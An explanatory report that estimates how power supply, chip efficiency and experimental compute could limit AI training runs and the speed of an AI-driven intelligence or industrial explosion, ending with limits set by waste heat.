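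The return depends heavily on better chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as the largest under construction, with 2,263 MW of computing equipment planned for the second quarter of 2028. That is 1.8 times the capacity of Colossus 2, reached about a year and a half after it. Capacity would therefore grow by roughly 50% a year, well short of doubling every 10 months. The site could still power the largest run EPRI forecasts for 2028, at 1–2 GW. A 4 GW run in 2030 would need a site much larger than any of these, or several sites working together.

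Construction has continued despite the pause in the record. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 GW in advanced construction for delivery in 2027, across 40 campuses that average 0.6 GW each.

Schedules slip, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that five sites would pass 1 GW, cooling included, between January and July 2026. By November, two had clearly done so and a third, in Abilene, Texas, was at about 1 GW. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta were still at roughly 0.8 GW.

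### The 2024 forecast of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four possible limits on training: power, chip manufacturing, data and the time signals take to travel between chips. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would be the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take a 400-fold increase, or tripling every year. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the record would already be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that a run that large has taken place.

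The hardware for such a run exists. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, all the chips in Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 20 times as much as Grok 4 took, though in practice SpaceX, which owns the site, shares it with other users. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 20 times larger still. To finish it in 100 days with chips like those in Colossus 2, the computing equipment would draw 25 GW. If efficiency grows 40% a year until the end of 2030, that falls to 6.4 GW, or 3.2 GW for a 200-day run. The forecast therefore still looks achievable, though late in 2030 rather than early.

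The claim that power would be the tightest limit has been less accurate so far, because the supply of memory chips seems to be a tighter limit in late 2026.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* argues that the United States could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the computing power of private companies. A 100-day run of that size would need the equivalent of 29 million H100s. All the AI chips sold through 2025 add up to about 20 million, so the project would have to take over much of the country's AI industry, including chips not yet made.

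### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get 10 GW in one place could spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each would draw about 0.8 GW on average, less than Colossus 2 draws.

In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites average the changes they calculated, so the copies stay identical. This takes a lot of bandwidth. Suppose the model has 10 trillion parameters and the change to each takes 16 bits. One full set of changes is 160 terabits, and a standard method of averaging requires each of 12 sites to send almost twice that, about 290 terabits. If a step takes a minute, every site needs a connection of about 5 terabits per second. Exchanging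 changes less often or at lower precision would reduce the bandwidth needed, but the model may learn less from each step.

The delay caused by distance is a smaller problem. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to cross 4,000 kilometres of optical fibre, which hardly matters if each training step lasts a minute.

The network is also unlikely to be the main expense. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of data centres at about $30 billion per gigawatt, so those for a 10 GW run would cost about $300 billion. Each billion dollars spent on fibre would add about 0.3% to that.

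Google has already trained a Gemini model across several metropolitan areas, and EPRI reports that the company has linked data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. Epoch AI still expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread runs over long distances. EPRI suggests that developers haven't yet used up the places with good grid connections, and that splitting a run makes it less efficient.

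Training over ordinary internet connections is much further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, sending 290 terabits would take eight weeks. Such projects have been growing about 20-fold a year but, according to the article, are unlikely to gather as much computing power as frontier developers this decade.

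Splitting a training run across several sites helps with local shortages of grid capacity, but it doesn't reduce the total electricity or the number of chips the run needs.

### When one run would need a tenth of US electricity

Large American generators supplied an average of 506 GW in 2025, so a tenth of that is 51 GW. The table extends EPRI's forecast beyond 2030 at its low, middle and high growth rates.

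| Start of year | 2.2 times a year (GW) | 2.6 times a year (GW) | 2.9 times a year (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 2029 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 2030 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 2031 | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| 2032 | 19 | 61 | 135 |
| 2033 | 43 | 158 | 390 |

The largest run passes 51 GW in early 2031 at the highest rate, in late 2031 at the middle rate and in early 2033 at the lowest. Building enough power plants to increase American generation by 3% a year would delay these dates by only two to four months. At the highest rate, one run would need more than three-quarters of the country's present electricity by 2033.

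None of this is a forecast for the years after 2030. A 51 GW cluster would cost about $1.5 trillion at $30 billion per gigawatt, and its owner would also need power for other work. EPRI says this kind of growth must slow "almost certainly by the 2030s", unless the economy changes drastically.

### If power or efficiency grows more slowly

If training runs stay the same length, their computation grows as fast as power multiplied by efficiency. The next table starts with the 10²⁸ FLOP that Colossus 2 could perform in 100 days at the end of 2026, and shows when the largest cluster could perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

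| Scenario | Growth in power | Growth in efficiency | Growth in computation | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent trend | 2.3 times | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | mid-2029 |
| Chips stop improving | 2.3 times | none | 2.3 times | mid-2030 |
| Power slows to 30% a year | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | end of 2031 |
| Both | 1.3 times | none | 1.3 times | 2038 |

The trend row is probably too early, given how few very large sites will open before late 2027.

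Slower growth in power matters more than slower growth in efficiency because power has been growing much faster. Power growth of 30% a year is also a realistic possibility, as it is a little above the 25% a year that the IEA expects for the electricity use of all AI-focused data centres up to 2030. The largest run can grow faster than that total for a while by taking a bigger share of it. If total AI capacity reached only 90 GW in 2030, a run of 4 to 16 GW would use 4–18% of it. Once a developer can't increase its share, its runs can grow only as fast as the whole industry.

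Chips are still too far below the energy-efficiency limit of CMOS technology to reach it before 2030, but their efficiency could improve more slowly as one-off gains run out.

Developers could partly make up for either slowdown by training for longer. Extending a run from 100 to 200 days doubles the computation without requiring more power, and long runs would be more worthwhile if chips improved more slowly. But a 14-month run, the longest that EPRI considers useful, would provide only about four times the computation of a 100-day run, and developers couldn't repeat that gain.

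A lack of money could also stop training runs from growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and grew a third faster than the rest of the industry, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, sustaining fourfold annual growth would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. According to the article, this is doubtful unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

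### What counts as the largest run?

EPRI's forecast describes training in which one large cluster works through a huge body of text, with all its chips exchanging updates at every step. Developers now also use large amounts of computation for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software makes successful behaviour more likely.

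Producing the attempts is inference, and the machines that do it don't need to be near the ones that update the model. They occasionally receive a new copy of the model and send back text and scores, which take much less bandwidth than a full set of parameter changes. A developer could therefore produce attempts wherever it has spare power, including at night on servers that answer customers during the day. The whole training run might use several gigawatts without any site drawing more than one gigawatt. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that a shift to reinforcement learning could also make frontier training harder for governments to track.

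Peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to how much of this work a chip can do, because generating text often depends on memory speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning that consists mostly of such inference could have grown faster than the FLOP figures indicate.

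A developer's total power may therefore be a better measure than the size of its largest cluster. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The last figure is over ten times the power of the 150 MW site where xAI trained Grok 3. In 2025 Epoch AI thought AI's power was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If inference takes a growing share, the largest run could stop growing while the total keeps rising. This could happen without a power shortage, because a developer might get better results by letting its models think for longer.

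### What a slowdown would do to timelines

Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as physical computation, would keep growing in every scenario in the table. EPRI cites an estimate that algorithms for language models have become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in 3.0 years on the recent trend, 4.1 years if power growth fell to 30% a year, and 5.1 years if chips also stopped improving. In that last case, physical computation would grow by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 3.2, but the thousandfold gain would take only about two years longer.

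These delays are underestimates if algorithms improve more slowly when developers have less computing power for experiments. If algorithmic progress fell to a factor of 1.5 a year in the most severe case, the thousandfold gain would take about ten years. AI systems that do research could shorten the delays by finding better algorithms with the same chips.

The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. A power shortage that starts in 2030 can't delay systems that developers build in 2028. A shortage would matter most if human-level AI needed many more orders of magnitude of computation, because each tenfold increase would take longer. At the recent rate, a tenfold increase in physical computation takes two years. It would take almost four if power grew at 30% a year, and nearly nine if chips also stopped improving.

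Even if power capacity stopped growing, developers could still use the gigawatts they had already built. A site the size of Colossus 2 could complete three 100-day runs of 10²⁸ FLOP every year, and more each time developers replaced its chips.

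## How do energy limits affect the speed of an AI takeoff?

Energy is more likely to limit how far an AI takeoff goes than how fast it starts. Better software makes AI more capable without extra power, so a takeoff could begin in existing data centres. It would soon slow down if AI research needs ever more computation for experiments, and economists don't yet know whether it does. Adding chips requires factories and power plants, and doubling the number of factories and plants would probably take about a year at first, even if robots did all the work. Energy available on Earth could eventually supply AI with about 100,000 times as much power as it used in 2025, but the waste heat could warm the planet dangerously before AI reached that level.

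### Three feedback loops

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI's abilities that AI itself drives. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops that could cause one:

- In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, better data and better ways to use finished models. The main delay is the three months or so that it takes to train a new model.
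- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and print a stock of chips, which takes many months.
- In the chip production loop, robots build and run chip factories and mine the raw materials. A new factory takes years.

| Loop | Delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow (orders of magnitude) | Extra power needed |
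| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Months | 50% | 12 | None |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 6 | None, if chips do more per joule |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 5 on Earth, 14 with all the Sun's energy | In proportion to the number of chips |

These chances are Forethought's rough guesses for each loop alone, once AI does all the work and if regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. Forethought estimates a 75% chance with the first two loops running together and 90% with all three.

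Better chips save power only if they perform more operations per joule. Forethought uses that measure to estimate how much chips could improve, but its historical evidence is about operations per dollar, which doubled about five times for each doubling of research input. A cheaper chip that uses as much energy as the old one doesn't help a developer who has run out of power. The delay of "many months" is also optimistic for chips that need a new manufacturing process and not just a new design, since IBM expects to need at least five years to bring its latest process to market.

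The delays limit how fast AI can improve. The room to grow limits how good it can eventually become, but more room can also increase the speed by giving progress longer to accelerate. Forethought puts the fastest conceivable pace at one doubling of effective compute a day, about 100 times the recent pace. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take ten days instead of about three years.

Forethought thinks this is conceivable because developers can test some improvements to a finished model within a day, and selected improvements of this kind have raised performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in computation would. Once these improvements run out, further progress depends on new training runs. If a run still took three months, a developer could train only four generations a year, however many AI researchers it had.

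### Is there room for 12 more orders of magnitude in software?

Forethought estimates the room for improvement in software by comparing AI training with human learning:

1. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up and learning. (This is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years.)
2. The first AI as capable as top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train. Forethought calls this model GPT-6 and assumes that it is as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.
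3. If each operation is equally useful in both, AI training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.
4. The brain isn't the limit either. Better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
5. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The first step depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computation. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for modelling the brain's mechanisms would put a person's learning at 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes the gap in step three between three and seven orders of magnitude. A newborn's brain also has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, whereas a model starts from random numbers. Counting some of that evolutionary search as training would shrink the gap.

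The figure of 10²⁹ FLOP now looks high. OpenAI already has a model named GPT-6, and a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, nearly three years. If the first AI to match top experts needs only 10²⁸ FLOP, the gap is four orders of magnitude instead of five.

The third step treats a person and a model as if they had learned the same amount. Large models have learned far more facts and languages than any person, so part of their extra computation went into learning those. But people can learn a new skill from far fewer examples, so it isn't clear whether a fairer comparison would raise or lower the result.

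More than half of the total comes from step four, which nobody has measured. Forethought argues that people spend little of their lives on focused study, that brains are biologically constrained, and that some people learn much better than others, which suggests that evolution didn't find the best design. These are good reasons to expect that some improvement on the brain is possible, but they don't favor an estimate of seven orders of magnitude over one of two. Cannell, who thinks the brain's algorithms are hard to beat, would presumably choose a much lower number.

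Adding three to seven orders of magnitude to four to ten, and subtracting one for the smaller training run, gives a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Even the bottom of that range is a millionfold improvement. At the recent rate of about threefold a year, software would take 13 years to improve by six orders of magnitude and 25 years to improve by 12. The ceiling therefore matters for a takeoff only if software improves much faster than it does now.

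### Can research speed up on a fixed power budget?

An AI that does research is a program, so making it more efficient lets a developer run more copies on the same chips and power. Leading developers employ thousands of human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI can match them using the same computing power per copy as today's AI.

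Whether AI systems doing AI research could keep accelerating progress depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Economists measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds enough AI researchers to make the next doubling come sooner. If r is below 1, progress speeds up when AI takes over the research and then gradually slows.

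Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, cite estimates of r from three areas of AI research that range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 18 months, so a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks. In the same 18 months, the power capacity of the largest data centre would grow only 3.5-fold if it kept doubling every 10 months, so developers would lose little without that growth.

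Energy limits could slow an AI takeoff because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computation for experiments, computation for running AI researchers, and computation for training as separate possible bottlenecks. The last three use the same chips and electricity. With a fixed power supply, a developer that runs more AI researchers has less computing power left for their experiments.

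Experiments might also have to grow as models do. A trick that helps a small model may fail on a large one, so developers test important ideas close to full scale. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software explosion probably can't happen if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They don't know whether experiments do need to grow that much, because researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments and might learn to predict more.

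Some theoretical work on AI takeoff doesn't address the effect of energy limits. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does research more cheaply from AI that can take over more kinds of research task, but its model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental computation.

### How easily can labour replace computation?

The economic test is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much companies change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies then use 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2.

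A standard formula combines the two inputs into research effort. With equal weights it is

> effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows what happens when compute stays fixed and labour grows. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of compute times labour.)

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
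| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between research effort and compute is above 1, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, for instance by choosing and designing them better. If it is below 1, extra effort can speed up progress only to a limit set by compute. Raising that limit requires either better chips or more chips and more power to run them.

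Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this formula with an equation for progress:

> rate of improvement in software = θ × A^φ × effort^λ

A is the efficiency of software and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether further percentage gains get easier (above 1) or harder (below 1), and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, so if σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is above 1, which is the same condition as r above 1. If σ is below 1, effort stops growing and progress explodes only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

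Many analysts assume that σ is exactly 1, in which case a lasting acceleration requires r times labour's share of research effort to exceed 1. With a labour share of 55%, an r of 1.2 to 1.9 gives a product of 0.66 to 1.05, and most of that range is too low. This calculation assumes that r measures the return to labour and compute together. Doubling a developer's electrical power would double research effort, because it could run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, while doubling software efficiency would raise effort by only 46%.

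To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, well into the range where labour can replace compute. They then repeated the analysis using the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, instead of the raw amount of compute. These experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than compute prices fell. The new estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically no different from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

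Both results depend on how companies divided their compute between research and training, but Whitfill and Wu didn't have that data. They found one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024 and assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training. The number of full-scale experiments a company could run is its research compute divided by its training compute, so this assumption makes the number the same for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption would do harm only if the true ratio changed over time, not if it was constant at a different value. Ostrovsky's figures suggest that final training runs use less than half of research and development compute, so the true ratio is uncertain even for recent years.

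The study shows that the answer depends on whether small experiments are good enough, but it cannot determine whether they are. Companies could help by publishing how they divide their compute between experiments, training and AI researchers.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The factor of two ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

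METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that matters most for energy, but outsiders can't check it. The assessment explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted parts include the analysis of bottlenecks.

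In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only algorithms sped up, they must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
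2. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and σ is 1, labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If that is right, a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the rate of progress, which suggests that compute already slows research considerably, though it hasn't stopped the acceleration. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, no amount of labour could have made algorithms improve more than twice as fast without more compute.

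Anthropic's compute for experiments may well have changed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. As a rough calculation, if labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, and both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity.

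Anthropic's experience shows that AI can speed up research substantially while compute is growing. It doesn't show whether software can accelerate on a fixed power budget, because Anthropic was adding chips and power throughout this period.

METR's estimate has strongly affected forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, the most bullish of them gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

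METR's report was the biggest single source for these forecasts, so they aren't independent confirmation. Simple extrapolations of other trends gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. If any of these dates is right, power shortages could do little to delay the start of a takeoff. It would run on data centres and power plants that are already operating or under construction, and American power supply probably won't become the main limit on AI until around 2028.

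Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take seriously the possibility that AI could automate its own research, but doubt the usual way of measuring it. Most tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Chan and colleagues report a more favourable case, in which an automated system's paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshop peer review is a low bar, however. METR's evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

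Their larger claim is that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. This applies much less to a company improving its own models, which takes few outsiders' permission, than to building power plants, which takes permits, pipelines and the consent of neighbours.

### How fast could factories and power plants multiply?

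In an industrial explosion, AI and robots would build factories and power plants. The factories would make more robots, which would build more factories. This would probably start later than an intelligence explosion, because robots are less capable at physical tasks than AI is at thinking tasks, and because building a factory takes longer than training a model.

In the first stage, AI could raise physical output without robots by directing human workers. This might make each worker about twice as productive, and better management might raise firms' output about threefold on top of that. If the number of manual workers also doubled because AI had taken over office jobs, physical output would rise roughly tenfold. The gain would happen only once, but it could relieve the shortage of construction workers and equipment that now delays data centres.

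After that, growth would depend on how quickly machines could copy themselves. Two rough calculations suggest about a year per doubling with present technology:

- In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Wear and raw materials would lengthen this, while AI management might shorten it by a factor of two to four.
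- A humanoid robot that did a productive worker's job could earn back its own cost in about five months. But robots also need factories and tools to work with, and their earnings would fall as their numbers grew. Allowing for such effects, and for cheaper design work by AI, again gives about a year.

Energy doesn't rule this out, because a solar panel generates the energy used to make it in roughly a year, often less in sunny places. But both calculations assume that the new economy puts nearly everything it makes into further growth, and that no mineral or specialised machine runs short. Chip factories are among the hardest things to copy because they depend on thousands of suppliers.

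Growth would speed up as industry gained experience. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. If robots followed the same pattern, their growth rate would double after every three doublings. The table shows how long industry would take to grow 100-fold and 300,000-fold at different rates. The six-year doubling time is how long the world's robot population last took to double.

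| Doubling time | 100 times | 300,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | 40 years | 109 years |
| 2 years | 13 years | 36 years |
| 1 year | 7 years | 18 years |
| 1 year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5 years | 6 years |

In the last row, the final doublings take about 11 days each. Such fast growth is conceivable, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. If the doubling time never fell below six weeks, the total would be only about five months longer. The early doublings take up most of the time, so permits, construction and politics in the first few years matter more than the ultimate speed of the machines.

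A doubling time of one year would at first be no faster than the recent growth of the largest AI sites. AI has grown that fast by using a rising share of the world's chips, turbines and money, which can't continue indefinitely. In an industrial explosion, AI's power supply could keep growing at that rate after its share stopped rising, because the whole economy would be growing with it.

### The ceilings on Earth and around the Sun

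Forethought estimates that chip production on Earth could grow by about five orders of magnitude. It calculates that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and that solar power could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives 300,000, which Forethought rounds down. AI-focused data centres already used 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, which reduces the first factor to 20–60 and the product to 60,000–180,000, still about five orders of magnitude.

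The second factor, 3,000, is extreme. The world generates an average of about 3.5 terawatts of electricity, and 3,000 times that is about 10¹⁶ watts. Sunlight at the ground averages about 185 watts per square metre across all latitudes, day and night, so panels that convert 30% of it would have to cover more than a third of Earth's surface. That is more than all the land, which covers 29%. If the factor applied to all human energy use instead of electricity alone, covering the whole planet wouldn't be enough.

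Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Forethought estimates that capturing all of the Sun's light in space would add another nine orders of magnitude of room for growth in effective compute. Including gains from software and from chips that approach the Landauer limit, the total room for growth would be about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the whole Sun. These totals are uncertain, since the software estimate alone could be off by six orders of magnitude in one direction and four in the other.

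Sharma estimates how many human brains' worth of computation a given power supply could run. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts in all forms. At 10¹² FLOP/J, this would sustain 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the equivalent of two billion brains if each brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Because nobody knows how much the brain computes, the number could range from 100 million to 10 billion. A civilisation with 10¹⁶ watts could run the equivalent of a trillion brains.

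Sharma concludes that physical capacity doesn't limit machine thinking today. He says the world already has the capacity for AI equivalent to tens of millions of human brains, but this is too high, because his own figures for 2024 give 180,000 to 1.1 million at the same 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain. Energy would limit any plan to give everyone a brain's worth of AI at 2026 efficiency. AI equivalent to two billion brains would take all the energy people now use for heating, transport, farming and industry, and one per cent of that energy would support 20 million, or about one for every 400 people. If chips became 100 times as efficient, giving 10 billion people one each would take 5% of present energy use.

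### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Current energy use of 2 × 10¹³ watts, spread over Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, adds 0.04 watts of heat per square metre. If energy use rose a hundredfold, the added heat would be 3.9 watts per square metre, about the same as from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Climate scientists expect that doubling to warm Earth by roughly 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, once the oceans have finished warming in response.

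The extra heat would amount to 6.3 × 10²² joules a year. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) puts the climate's heat capacity at 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, so temperatures would initially rise by about 0.13°C a year, on top of greenhouse warming.

At 2% annual growth, energy use would take more than 230 years to rise a hundredfold, so waste heat is a distant problem for an ordinary economy. In an industrial explosion with a one-year doubling time, the same rise would take about seven years. Using 10¹⁶ watts, about five times the level after a hundredfold rise, would release 20 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The usual rules for estimating warming may not hold that far outside past experience.

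Some energy sources add more heat to Earth than others. Fossil fuels, nuclear power and solar power beamed from space all add heat that Earth wouldn't otherwise have received. Solar panels on the ground partly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. They add little heat over dark sea or forest. A bright desert reflects about a third of the sunlight and a panel reflects perhaps a tenth, so the heat added by panels there would nearly equal the electricity they produce.

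AI currently affects the climate far more through the carbon dioxide from its power plants than through its waste heat. Zhu and Zhu argue that this heat could help push the climate past a critical threshold within four to five years. They start from Earth's energy imbalance, the 1.36 watts per square metre by which incoming energy exceeds outgoing energy, and describe it as waste heat. But greenhouse gases cause nearly all of the imbalance by slowing the escape of heat to space. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, which comes to 0.000035 watts per square metre, or about 1/40,000 of the imbalance.

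The limit set by waste heat on Earth still leaves AI a lot of room to grow, because AI uses so little energy today. If total energy use rose a hundredfold and AI took 10–30% of it, AI would have 11,000 to 33,000 times as much power as in 2025. That is at least four orders of magnitude, compared with Forethought's five. More efficient chips and better software could then raise effective compute further without adding heat. Computers in orbit around the Sun would avoid the limit because they radiate their heat into space, but using them would first require building and launching the panels, radiators and chips.
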